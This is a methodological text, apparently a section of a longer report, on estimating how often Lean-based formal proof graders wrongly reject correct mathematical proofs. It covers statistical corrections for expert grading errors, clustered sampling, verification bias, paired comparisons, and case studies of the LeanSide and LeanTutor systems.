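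Using a strong model's grades as the reference would be much cheaper but risky, because the model may credit proofs that human experts mark down. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that received 30 of 42 points from the official markers at the 2026 IMO. Two separate model-based evaluations had credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official markers gave each proof only one point. If Lean had rejected these proofs, an evaluator using the model grades would have wrongly counted two false negatives.

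### Why a matching final answer is not enough

Many problems have a known final answer, and comparing answers is reliable and takes little effort. Luong and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to compare them. It rejected 8 of the 525 answers that people had judged correct (1.5%) and accepted 1 of the 275 judged wrong. Answer comparison is a suitable reference for a pipeline that checks only answers, such as the one in the candies example.

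A grade based only on the final answer cannot serve as the reference for a pipeline that checks whole proofs. Luong and colleagues describe a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes every real value and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A model assumed that g has the form ax + b, derived a² = a + 20, discarded the negative solution and concluded that g(x) = 5x. The answer is right, but the model never ruled out functions of any other form, which is the difficult part. An olympiad marker would give this solution few points or none.

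Models give correct answers with invalid proofs often enough to distort a false-negative rate. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. Suppose 100 solutions have the right answer and 70 of them have a valid proof. A perfect proof checker would accept those 70 and reject the other 30. If the answer key were the reference, the checker would appear to have a false-negative rate of 30%, even though it had made no mistakes.

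### What experts let pass and Lean does not

Mathematicians write for readers who can fill in routine steps. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that their human graders in complex analysis often accepted implicit steps in standard integrals where AI judges deducted marks. Lean requires those steps, and if the prover can't supply them, Lean-based grading produces a false negative by rejecting a solution that experts consider complete.

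Unstated conventions can cause more serious problems because they affect what the theorem means. One QEDBench problem assumes that every set of n/2 vertices in an n-vertex graph has many neighbours, and asks for a proof that a certain path exists. It does not specify what n/2 means when n is odd. Under the rubric, a proof that ignores this ambiguity can still get 0.9, which is a pass.

An autoformalizer has to choose how to interpret a set size of n/2 when n is odd. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7/2 is 3, and the usual argument works with the size rounded down. If the autoformalizer treats n/2 as an exact fraction, no set of vertices has that size. The assumption then holds for every graph, even one without edges, and the theorem is false. Lean would reject every correct solution because of a detail that the graders had good reason to ignore.

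Experts can also be stricter than Lean. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model cited an advanced theorem to skip the central derivation. Lean accepts any theorem in Mathlib, however advanced. If the task was to prove a result from first principles, a Lean-based pipeline could pass a proof that the experts had good reason to fail.

Better graders can't remove these differences, since each side may be applying its own standard correctly. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which omissions and citations a correct proof may contain. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote such guidelines with their judges, tried them on about 300 proofs, and graded around a third of those twice. They revised the instructions where the judges had found them ambiguous.

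### Correcting for mistakes in the grades

Even with clear guidelines, experts miss errors. These misses tend to make a Lean pipeline look worse than it is, because when an expert passes a flawed proof and Lean correctly rejects it, the rejection is counted as a false negative.

To calculate the effect, let p be the share of solutions that are truly correct. Experts pass a share s of the correct solutions and a share f of the incorrect ones. The pipeline's true false-negative rate is b and its true false-acceptance rate is a. Assume for now that the experts and the pipeline make their mistakes independently.

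Experts then pass ps + (1 − p)f of all solutions. Among these, the pipeline rejects psb that are correct and (1 − p)f(1 − a) that are not. The observed false-negative rate is therefore

P(rejected | expert-passed) = [psb + (1 − p)f(1 − a)] / [ps + (1 − p)f].

Take p = 0.30, s = 0.95, f = 0.05, b = 0.20 and a = 0.05, and apply them to 20,000 solutions:

- Of the 6,000 correct solutions, experts pass 5,700, and the pipeline rejects 1,140 of those.
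- Of the 14,000 incorrect solutions, experts pass 700, and the pipeline rejects 665 of those.
- The observed rate is (1,140 + 665) / (5,700 + 700) = 1,805 / 6,400, or about 28%.

The true false-negative rate is 20%, but more than a third of the apparent false negatives are the experts' mistakes. Even a perfect pipeline would show a rate of about 11%, because it would reject the 700 incorrect solutions among the 6,400 that the experts accepted. Grades of this quality therefore cannot be used to tell whether the true rate is 2% or 5% unless the evaluator corrects for the experts' errors.

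The distortion is worst when few solutions are correct, because the experts then have more flawed proofs to miss. With the other values unchanged:

| Share of solutions truly correct | Observed false-negative rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 43% | 25% |
| 68% | 22% |

Two studies of the same pipeline could therefore report 22% and 33% simply because one used solutions from a stronger model.

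The correction runs the formula backwards. Let q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f], the share of expert-passed solutions that really are correct. Then

b = [observed rate − (1 − q)(1 − a)] / q.

In the example, q is 0.89, and the formula turns 28.2% back into 20%. The evaluator won't know a exactly either, since the observed false-acceptance rate is 6.7% instead of the true 5%, but using 6.7% only raises the corrected b to 20.2%.

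The harder part is finding s and f. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated their judges' error rate from the 90.4% agreement. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs with probability e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.904, which gives e of about 5% and hence the values s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. This calculation assumes that judges fail correct proofs as often as they pass flawed ones, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose this way, the same agreement rate would imply s = 1 and f of about 8%, and the observed rate in the example would be 32%.

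More graders help a lot if their mistakes are independent. If two people grade each solution and a third settles disagreements, as in QEDBench, and each person is wrong 5% of the time, the final verdict is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The pipeline with a true rate of 20% would then have a measured rate of 21%. But experts may overlook the same subtle error, so the improvement is probably smaller.

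The pipeline's mistakes may not be independent of the experts' either. A marker and an autoformalizer are both more likely to fail on a correct proof if it is long and messy. If both reject it, it isn't counted as a false negative. Likewise, an expert and a prover may both accept a flawed proof because each fills in a gap that should have counted against it. Shared mistakes like these lower the observed rate, so the formula can overcorrect. It gives a reasonable idea of how much errors in the grades might matter, but a precise figure requires regrading the doubtful solutions.

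### Regrading disputed solutions

Sending only the 1,805 apparent false negatives back to the experts biases the estimate downward, because every changed grade removes a false negative and none can add one. The graders would also know that Lean had rejected everything in the batch, and some would look harder for a flaw or start treating omitted routine steps as errors. If they correctly fail the 665 flawed proofs but also wrongly fail a quarter of the 1,140 correct ones, the estimate falls to 855/5,450, about 16%, which is now too low.

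The regrading therefore has to be blind, with graders seeing neither the first mark nor Lean's verdict. It also has to include the opposite kind of dispute, where the experts failed a proof that Lean accepted. The example has 905 of these, of which 240 are correct proofs. Regrading them reclassifies those 240 as correct and improves the estimate of the false-acceptance rate. Including both kinds of dispute also prevents graders from guessing Lean's verdict just because a proof is in the batch.

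The batch should also include some undisputed proofs. If graders resolved all 2,710 disputes perfectly, the estimate would be 19.1%, which is still slightly too low. The experts and Lean had both rejected another 60 correct proofs, and regrading only the disputes would miss them. Regrading a random sample of the proofs on which the experts and Lean agreed shows how common such cases are.

Grayzel tried blind regrading on a small scale, with AI judges in place of Lean. Judged against the human marks on IMO-GradingBench, a panel of three models that passed a proof only if all three did had wrongly failed 76 proofs and wrongly passed 45. GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 of these proofs without seeing any earlier verdict. Its verdict matched the panel's on 8 of 15 apparent false negatives and 10 of 25 apparent false acceptances. If GPT-5.5's verdicts were taken as final and the same proportion held for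 all 76 apparent false negatives, the panel's false-negative rate would fall from 22% to about 12%. Fifteen proofs and another model's verdicts are weak evidence for such a large change, and Grayzel does not treat the regrades as the truth.

The reasons GPT-5.5 gave are more useful than the totals. It usually accepted the broad argument and based its verdict on a single technical point, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The evaluator has to write a rule about citations and apply it to the whole collection, because another expert opinion on each proof won't settle that kind of dispute.

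## How to estimate the rate from a graded sample

Suppose an evaluator takes 30 problems, draws ten solutions to each that experts judged correct, and runs all 300 through a formalize-then-check grader. The grader rejects 60 of them, so the estimated false-negative rate is 60/300 = 20%. A different set of 30 problems would have given a somewhat different figure, and a second run on the same problems might too. Some design mistakes can also push the estimate far from the true rate, and collecting more data in the same way won't correct them.

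### A protocol

1. Freeze the pipeline before any test solution goes through it. This includes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, the models and prompts, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and memory.
2. Choose problems by subject and difficulty. Five subjects, three levels of difficulty and two problems for each combination make 30.
3. Have experts grade a pool of solutions to each problem without seeing the pipeline's verdicts.
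4. For each problem, draw ten solutions at random from those the experts passed and five from those they failed. The failed solutions serve as controls.
5. Run every solution five times, and record each verdict and the last stage the solution reached.
6. Calculate the false-negative rate from the correct solutions and the false-acceptance rate from the controls, with intervals that allow for several solutions sharing a problem.

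The time limit needs care because it can turn a slow success into a rejection. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), one pilot run took 17 hours to prove its theorem, so a grader with a 12-hour limit would have rejected it. Lean's own limit, `maxHeartbeats`, counts computation instead of seconds, so it is reproducible. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes early runs with this limit switched off, in which a runaway search continued until an outside timer stopped the whole build.

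The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to handle failed runs. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) reran every trial that ended in a timeout, a memory failure or an API error, and did not count the failed one. That may be reasonable when comparing provers, but a false-negative rate should include timeouts and memory failures. The evaluator should therefore discard and rerun a trial only if it failed because of an outage unrelated to the solution, such as a lost connection to the model.

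Requiring ten correct solutions per problem can bias the sample towards easy problems, because hard ones may have only three or four. It is better to keep the hard problems and decide beforehand whether the average weights solutions or problems equally. The solutions should come from the people or models whose work the grader will mark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one model's outputs apply to another's only if the judge behaves the same way on both. A Lean pipeline might behave differently, since one model may write out its algebra while another skips it.

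The first grading has to be blind, just as regrading does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed labellers an automatic judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this anchors people. Its check for this effect had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point shift. The simplest safeguard is to finish the grading before running the pipeline.

The controls expose a pipeline that accepts nearly everything, and they also make the results useful on ungraded solutions. With β again for the false-negative rate and α for the false-acceptance rate, the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives

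share correct = (share accepted − α) / (1 − α − β).

If β = 20%, α = 5%, and the pipeline accepts 38% of a batch, then about 0.33/0.75 = 44% of the batch is correct. This correction needs more than a handful of controls. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the same correction with only three labels of one kind, three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

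### An interval for 60 rejections out of 300

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the observed rate, n the number of solutions and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.2 and n = 300, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.2064 ± 0.0457)/1.0128, or 15.9% to 24.9%. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(60, 300).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the same interval.

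Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for evaluations of language models. Here it gives 15.5% to 24.5%, so the choice hardly matters, but it matters more with small samples or rates near zero. If the pipeline accepted none of the 150 controls, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly suggesting certainty that false acceptances never happen, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 2.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that with 100 questions the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Adding two rejections and two acceptances to the data before using the textbook formula gives a quick approximation to the Wilson interval.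 Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, found that adding four observations in this way works best at the 95% level.

All these formulas assume that the 300 solutions are independent, and they are not.

### Ten solutions to one problem

The ten solutions to a problem share a formal statement, or at least the difficulty of writing one. If the autoformalizer misreads the problem, or if Mathlib lacks a definition that the problem uses, most of the ten will probably fail together. The 60 rejections might therefore be distributed like this:

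| Solutions rejected, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pipeline accepted every solution to 12 of the problems, while three problems account for 23 of the 60 rejections. One way to measure this clustering is to add up the squared differences between each problem's number of rejections and the average of 2. The total is 178, which is 3.7 times the total of about 30 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 48 expected if the solutions were independent.

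This ratio is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to describe how much precision a clustered sample loses. *GYROval* (2026), which applies it to AI evaluation, gives the formula

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of solutions per problem and ρ is the correlation between two solutions to the same problem. With m = 10, a design effect of 3.7 corresponds to ρ = 0.3, because 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

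Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives 300/3.7, so the 300 solutions contain about as much information as 81 independent ones. Putting n = 81 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 13% to 30%. The data therefore don't establish that the pipeline rejects fewer than a quarter of correct solutions, though a reader who saw only the original interval might conclude that it does.

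Losses of this size are common. Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, it made the standard error 1.9 times as large, close to the ratio in this example (√3.7 ≈ 1.9).

More solutions to the same problems help surprisingly little. The table keeps the rate at 20% and ρ at 0.3:

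| Problems | Solutions per problem | Total solutions | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 13% to 30% |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 90 | 13% to 29% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 | 14% to 27% |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 162 | 15% to 27% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 15% to 26% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 16% to 25% |

Doubling the number of solutions per problem raises the effective sample size from 81 to only 90, and with 30 problems it can never exceed 30/0.3 = 100. Spreading the original 300 solutions over 60 problems raises it to 136 without adding solutions to grade. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, an evaluator would need roughly 910 solutions at ten per problem, but only about 390 at three per problem. Graders must learn a new marking scheme for each added problem, but grading two to five solutions per problem will usually be a better use of their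 time than grading ten.

The interval of 13% to 30% is approximate because thirty problems give only a rough estimate of ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the interval would be 12% to 32%. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals of the kind Miller recommends were still too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well at every sample size they tried.

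Estimates for individual subjects are much less precise. With five subjects, each has 60 solutions spread across six problems, an effective sample of about 16. A subject with a 20% rejection rate would have an interval of roughly 7% to 44%, so ranking subjects from this sample would mean very little.

### When experts grade only some of the solutions

Expert time is expensive, and it is tempting to grade only the solutions that look interesting. Suppose the 300 correct solutions sit in a larger ungraded pool of 700. The pipeline accepts 240 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 400 incorrect ones, and rejects the rest. The evaluator, who is interested in wrongful rejections, has experts grade all 440 rejected solutions and a random tenth of the 260 accepted ones:

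| Pipeline's verdict | Solutions | Share graded | Graded solutions found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 440 | 100% | 60 |
| Accepted | 260 | 10% | 24 |

Of the graded solutions, 84 are correct, and the pipeline rejected 60 of those, an apparent false-negative rate of 71%. If the experts had instead graded every accepted solution and a tenth of the rejected ones, they would have found 240 correct solutions among those accepted and about 6 among those rejected. The apparent rate would then be 6/246, or 2.4%, although the true rate is 20% in both cases.

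Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a cancer scan for 500 people. Most people with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans do. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan appears to miss 9% of cancers. After correction, the estimate rises to 43%.

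The correction divides each count by the probability that a solution with that verdict was graded. If experts grade a share g of the rejected solutions and find R correct ones, and grade a share h of the accepted solutions and find A correct ones, then

false-negative rate = (R/g) / (R/g + A/h).

In the table, the estimated rate is (60/1) / (60/1 + 24/0.1) = 60/300 = 20%, because each of the 24 correct acceptances represents ten in the full pool. The other design gives (6/0.1) / (6/0.1 + 240/1), which is also 20%.

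Both designs can be corrected, but it is much safer to grade all the rejected solutions and a sample of the accepted ones. Almost all the accepted solutions are correct, so a small sample is enough. If the experts found 22 or 26 correct acceptances instead of 24, the estimate would be 21% or 19%. If they graded only a tenth of the rejected solutions, they could easily find 4 or 8 correct ones instead of 6, and the estimate would be 14% or 25%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in their example, where the scan's corrected miss rate would have fallen from 43% to 23% if biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five.

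The correction works only if the selection of solutions for expert grading depends only on the verdict or other information the evaluator has recorded. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, develop newer versions of the method that rest on the same kind of assumption. The correction would fail if experts graded only the rejections that students appealed, because students with correct proofs are probably more likely to appeal. It also fails if nobody grades any accepted solutions, because h is then zero and no weight can recover the missing count.

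The evaluator also cannot assume that "correct" and "error" labels are equally reliable. *LeanPRM* used Claude Opus 5 to blindly audit labels from Lean. The model disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors to be sound. Most of those 13 had failed in Lean for formal reasons. An audit of the accepted proofs alone would have made the labels look highly reliable. If the collection is small enough, it is best to grade everything, as Guo and colleagues did with the student proofs in their study.

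### Repeated runs and repeated attempts

A language model can translate the same solution well on one run and badly on the next, and the total number of rejections may hide this. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a Lean prover three times on 244 competition theorems. With Claude Haiku 5.5 it proved 212, 214 and 213 of them, but the result changed between runs for 8 theorems. With GPT-6 Luna it proved 202, 203 and 204, and the result changed for 11. The prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) was steadier, solving the same problems in all three runs on a set of 427.

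Suppose the pipeline always accepts 220 of the 300 solutions, always rejects 40, and rejects each of the remaining 40 half the time. An average run would then reject 40 + 20 = 60 solutions, or 20%. Most runs would reject between 54 and 66, giving a rate of 18% to 22%.

This range is much narrower than 13% to 30% because it covers only the randomness of the pipeline. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes evaluations that report only the variation between runs, because rerunning the same questions cannot show how the result depends on which questions were chosen. The evaluator should average each solution's verdicts over its runs before calculating the interval across problems, and should not treat five runs of 300 solutions as 1,500 observations. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the variance of the estimated rate by only about 6%,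 so adding new problems is again more useful than adding runs.

Repeated runs are more useful for estimating the effect of a larger budget. If a pipeline accepts a solution when any of five attempts succeeds, it will still reject the 40 hopeless solutions and about one of the 40 uncertain ones, so its false-negative rate falls from 20% to about 14%. An estimate of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, would be far too low because it assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

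A standard formula estimates the benefit from runs that the evaluator has already done. If c of n runs accepted a solution, the chance that at least one of k attempts accepts it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A solution accepted in two of five runs has a 40% chance with one attempt, 70% with two and 90% with three. The number of attempts can change the results a great deal. Acharya and colleagues' prover with Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 56% of theorems with one attempt to 72% with five, before its more elaborate search began. On the harder problems of *CAM-Bench* (2026), which covers computational and applied mathematics, GPT-5.4 went from 3.0% with one attempt to 11.7% with 32.

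Extra attempts also give incorrect solutions more chances to pass. If the pipeline accepts 5% of the controls on each run, accepting any success in five runs would raise the false-acceptance rate to about 23% if the runs were independent, but leave it at 5% if the same controls passed every time. The evaluator should therefore apply the same rule to the controls and report both rates.

### Comparing two pipelines

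Suppose a second pipeline, B, rejects only 45 of the same 300 solutions, while the original pipeline, A, rejects 60. If the two had seen different solutions, a difference of 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.11, even ignoring the clustering). But they saw the same ones, so the evaluator can look at where they disagreed:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 230 | 10 | 240 |
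| **A rejects** | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| **Total** | 255 | 45 | 300 |

McNemar's test ignores the 265 solutions on which the pipelines agree. If they were equally good, each of the 35 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is

z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) = 2.54,

which gives p = 0.011. For small numbers of disagreements, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called the mid-p test. It never exceeded its intended error rate in the 9,595 scenarios they examined, whereas the traditional exact test was so cautious that it often missed real differences. On these data the mid-p value is also 0.011.

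A few theorems can greatly change how strong the evidence is that one method beats another. In Acharya and colleagues' study, their prover with GPT-6 Luna solved 10 theorems that a rival method missed and missed only 1 that the rival solved, which is good evidence of an improvement (mid-p = 0.006). With Claude Haiku 5.5, the counts were 5 and 2, which could easily be chance (mid-p = 0.29).

Clustering matters here too, because McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. B might have gained most of its 25 solutions by correctly translating three problem statements that A gets wrong. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a version of the test for clustered pairs, due to Durkalski and colleagues. With ten solutions per problem, this version subtracts each problem's losses from its gains, then divides the square of the sum of these differences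 by the sum of their squares. Suppose 23 of B's gains come from A's three worst problems (8, 8 and 7), the other two gains come from separate problems, and two more problems account for five losses each. The statistic is 15²/229 = 0.98, and p rises to 0.32. B did better on a few problems, but there is little evidence that it would do better on new ones.

Averaging over runs helps more with comparisons than with estimating a single rate. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference evaluators could detect was about 8 percentage points with pairing alone, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. A difference seen in a single run can disappear when the run is repeated. In *Faithful Autoformalization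 via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a repair method for formal translations beat a random alternative by 124 to 118 in the main run on one set of tasks, but averaged 124 against 125 in two repeat runs.

An evaluator who compares many pipelines will eventually find a difference by luck. Five pipelines allow ten pairwise comparisons, so the evaluator should adjust the p-values with a method such as Holm's. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluations, applies Holm's method to every comparison, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report. The evaluator should also compare the two pipelines on the controls, since B may just be more lenient.

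### Tuning on the test problems

The estimate of 20% applies to new problems only if nobody adjusted the pipeline to suit the 30 in the sample. Even trying many settings and keeping the best one can make the estimate too low. If 20 settings were equally good and differed only in the random variation described above, the one with the fewest rejections would be expected to reject about 54 solutions instead of 60, for an apparent rate of 18%. Rerunning that setting on the same problems would reveal this error, but not the more serious one of reading the failures and adding the lemmas that those 30 problems needed, because that improvement would appear on every run over the same problems and disappear on others.

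The remedy is to develop the pipeline on problems that are not used to estimate the rate. The split has to be by problem because a lemma written for one solution may also help Lean verify the other nine solutions to the same problem. Acharya and colleagues made all their design choices on 243 theorems and ran the final system once on the other 244. Bourigault and colleagues tested the effect of this separation when choosing among 125 combinations of thresholds for accepting Lean's verdicts. Choosing a combination on one set of problems and checking it once on another produced a rule with an acceptable error guarantee in 12 of 20 random splits of the data. Choosing and checking on the same problems, with a statistical penalty for having tried 125 combinations, produced no rule with an acceptable guarantee.

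### What a report should state

Medical journals have long had a checklist for studies that compare a test with a reference standard. The 2015 version, by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, has 30 items, and a version for AI followed in 2025. For a Lean-based grader, a report should state:

- the versions of Lean, Mathlib and the models, the prompts, the limits on time, memory and attempts, and the rule for reruns;
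- where the problems and solutions came from, how the evaluator selected them, and how many there were of each subject and difficulty;
- who graded the solutions, the pass mark, the estimated error rate of the grades, and whether graders could see the pipeline's verdicts;
- the full table of expert verdicts against pipeline verdicts, with abstentions and breakdowns shown separately;
- the false-negative rate with its interval, the number of problems as well as solutions, and the design effect;
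- the false-acceptance rate on the controls, with its own interval;
- the probability of grading for accepted and for rejected solutions, if experts did not grade everything;
- the number of runs, the number of solutions whose verdict changed, and the rule that turned several attempts into one verdict;
- how many versions of the pipeline the developers tried, and on which problems;
- the stage at which each false negative stopped, so that others can divide the losses by cause;
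- a file with the verdict on every solution in every run, which anyone comparing a new pipeline on the same solutions will need.

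## What direct comparisons with human graders have found

Guo and colleagues' evaluation of LeanSide, published in October 2026, comes closest to directly measuring a false-negative rate. The Lean pipeline rejected 15 (27%) of the 56 student proofs that their experts judged fully correct. Several other studies compare Lean results with human judgements, but they count different things, and their figures are easily mistaken for false-negative rates.

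### LeanSide in a linear algebra course

Guo and colleagues ran LeanSide for 13 weeks in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and released 14 questions during the course. One question asked students to show that no entry of a vector is larger in absolute value than the vector's length, and another that eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal if they belong to different eigenvalues.

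The figures come from two-hour sessions with individual students, who wrote proofs, read the system's feedback and revised their work. The researchers held 27 sessions and could use 23. Students could consult their notes and the web but not AI tools, and the researchers encouraged them to pick questions they were unsure about. Two researchers who had taken or audited the course judged the proofs against each question's rubric. Both independently judged six students' sessions, and the course instructor settled their disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

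The students submitted 137 proofs. The experts found 56 fully correct, 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 with only correct steps but an unfinished argument. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs and marked another 4 as incomplete. A pass/fail grader would reject all 15, for a false-negative rate of 15/56 = 27%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 40%.

LeanSide reports an error when the prover fails on one of the proof's steps. It reports an incomplete proof when every step passes but the assembler can't derive the theorem from them, or when the assembled proof uses more than two "rubric lemmas", ready-made lemmas that correspond to items in the marking scheme. The limit on rubric lemmas governs how much detail a student must give. Lean would accept a proof that exceeds it, so some of the four "incomplete" verdicts may not be due to failures in translation or proof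 search.

Guo and colleagues describe wrongful acceptances as very rare. They found one wrong step that was translated faithfully but still passed, because the system had classified it as repeating a known fact and doesn't check such steps.

Guo and colleagues give two main causes for the wrongly rejected steps but don't report how many steps each accounts for. The first is that the prover fails to prove a true claim, usually because the student took an uncommon route or stated a true fact that no expected solution needs. Sometimes the theorem was missing from both Mathlib and LeanSide's own lemma library, and sometimes a claim that is trivial on paper needed a long formal proof. The second is that the student doesn't state what type of object a symbol represents. For example, a student writing about the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, might write P = UΣV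 without saying that U, Σ and V are matrices. Anyone taking the course would know, but the translator could treat them as real numbers, and the step would then fail. The researchers acknowledge that they could have classified these cases as unfaithful translations instead, so their results don't cleanly separate mistranslations from prover failures.

### Why 4% of steps becomes 20% of proofs

The results for single steps look much better. The experts counted 1,038 correct steps, 117 wrong ones and 4 that were too ambiguous to judge. They considered the translations of 18 correct steps unfaithful. LeanSide rejected 40 of the remaining 1,020, or 3.9%.

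The 137 proofs had 1,159 steps, or about eight and a half each. If steps failed independently, as in the earlier ten-step example, a correct proof would fail with probability 1 − (1 − 40/1,020)⁸ = 27% if it had eight steps, and 30% if it had nine. The comparable observed rate is 11/56, or 20%, which doesn't count proofs that LeanSide called incomplete as failures because they had no rejected steps.

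A plausible reason for the difference is that failures cluster in the same proofs. Fifty-six proofs of average length would contain about 19 rejected steps. If those steps were scattered at random, they would fall in about 16 proofs, but LeanSide reported errors in only 11, which would average 1.7 rejected steps each. Both causes that Guo and colleagues describe would produce such clusters. If the translator mistakes a matrix for a real number, every later step that mentions the matrix may be rejected too. A student who uses an uncommon approach may take several steps in a row that the lemma library doesn't cover.

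The difference between 11 and 16 is also small enough to be chance, and the calculation assumes that the fully correct proofs were as long as the others and lost steps at the same rate, which the paper doesn't report. The results still show that a low rejection rate for steps doesn't guarantee a low one for whole proofs. A developer could truthfully say that LeanSide accepts 96% of correct, faithfully translated steps, and few readers would guess that it rejects a quarter of correct proofs.

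### How far the 27% generalizes

At least six of the 56 correct proofs must be resubmissions of work that was already correct, because the 137 submissions came from 50 attempts, each by one student at one question. Students who thought an error message was mistaken often submitted the same proof again or added detail to help the prover. If there were exactly six repeats, LeanSide's false-negative rate on first correct submissions would be 18% (9/50) if it rejected all six and 30% (15/50) if it accepted them all.

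Resubmitting could help because the verdict is partly random. One student got a confusing error on an unfinished proof and submitted it again unchanged. The second time, the assembler succeeded and the system returned a useful hint.

The Wilson interval does not account for any of this. It also assumes the proofs are independent, but they come from 23 students and 14 questions, so many share an author or a formal statement. A design effect of 2 would widen the interval from 17%–40% to 14%–45%.

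The human grades also have limits. The experts reviewed the generated Lean code as well as the proofs, so they probably knew which proofs LeanSide had rejected. They also applied the course rubric, under which a mathematically valid step could count as wrong if it didn't match the expected level of detail. "Fully correct" therefore means acceptable in this course, and a different instructor might have passed more or fewer proofs.

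Before the study began, the researchers prepared LeanSide's library for these questions. They used strong models to prove the rubric lemmas, tried the library on full-credit student proofs from earlier exams, and added a lemma wherever the prover failed. This fixed many failures, so LeanSide would probably reject more correct proofs on a new question with no library.

The choice of models has the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues used fast models with weaker reasoning because students were waiting for feedback and the course had a limited budget. They expect stronger models to reduce the false negatives. The 27% rate is for a cheap system that its developers had carefully prepared for 14 questions, and the rate for an expensive system with no preparation could be very different.

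The students were good at spotting the system's mistakes, and a wrongful rejection does much less harm when the recipient can recognize it. They agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback and 91% of the accurate feedback. One student explained that it is much easier to be sure of a single step than of a whole proof, so if the step in an error message was clearly right, he blamed the system.

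### What LeanTutor's percentages count

The same research group had built an earlier system, *LeanTutor* (June 2025), whose step-by-step translation succeeded on 18.0% of correct proofs. The experiment measured how closely the translations matched a reference, and no human graded the proofs, so the 82% failure rate is not a false-negative rate against human grading.

The 150 correct proofs covered 75 theorems about the natural numbers from the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to Lean. The researchers wrote the proofs themselves, in two styles, by turning each tactic of an existing Lean proof into an English sentence, so they knew the proofs were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, then translated each proof once.

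A tactic counted as correct if it matched the reference tactic or left Lean in the same state apart from variable names. A proof counted as correct only if all its tactics were correct and in the right order. Translating step by step, the model got 56.8% of 900 tactics right, but only 27 of the 150 proofs (18.0%) completely right. For incorrect proofs, a translation counted as a success if it was correct up to the missing step and Lean then reported an error there. The success rate on these was 30.1%.

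Valid translations that took a different route from the reference did not count as matches. When the model translated whole proofs at once, 40 of the 150 translations matched the reference, but 50 compiled as complete proofs. A grader that accepted only those 50 would have rejected the other 100, or 67%. This figure is closer to a false-negative rate than the share that failed to match, though some of the 50 may not have followed the English text.

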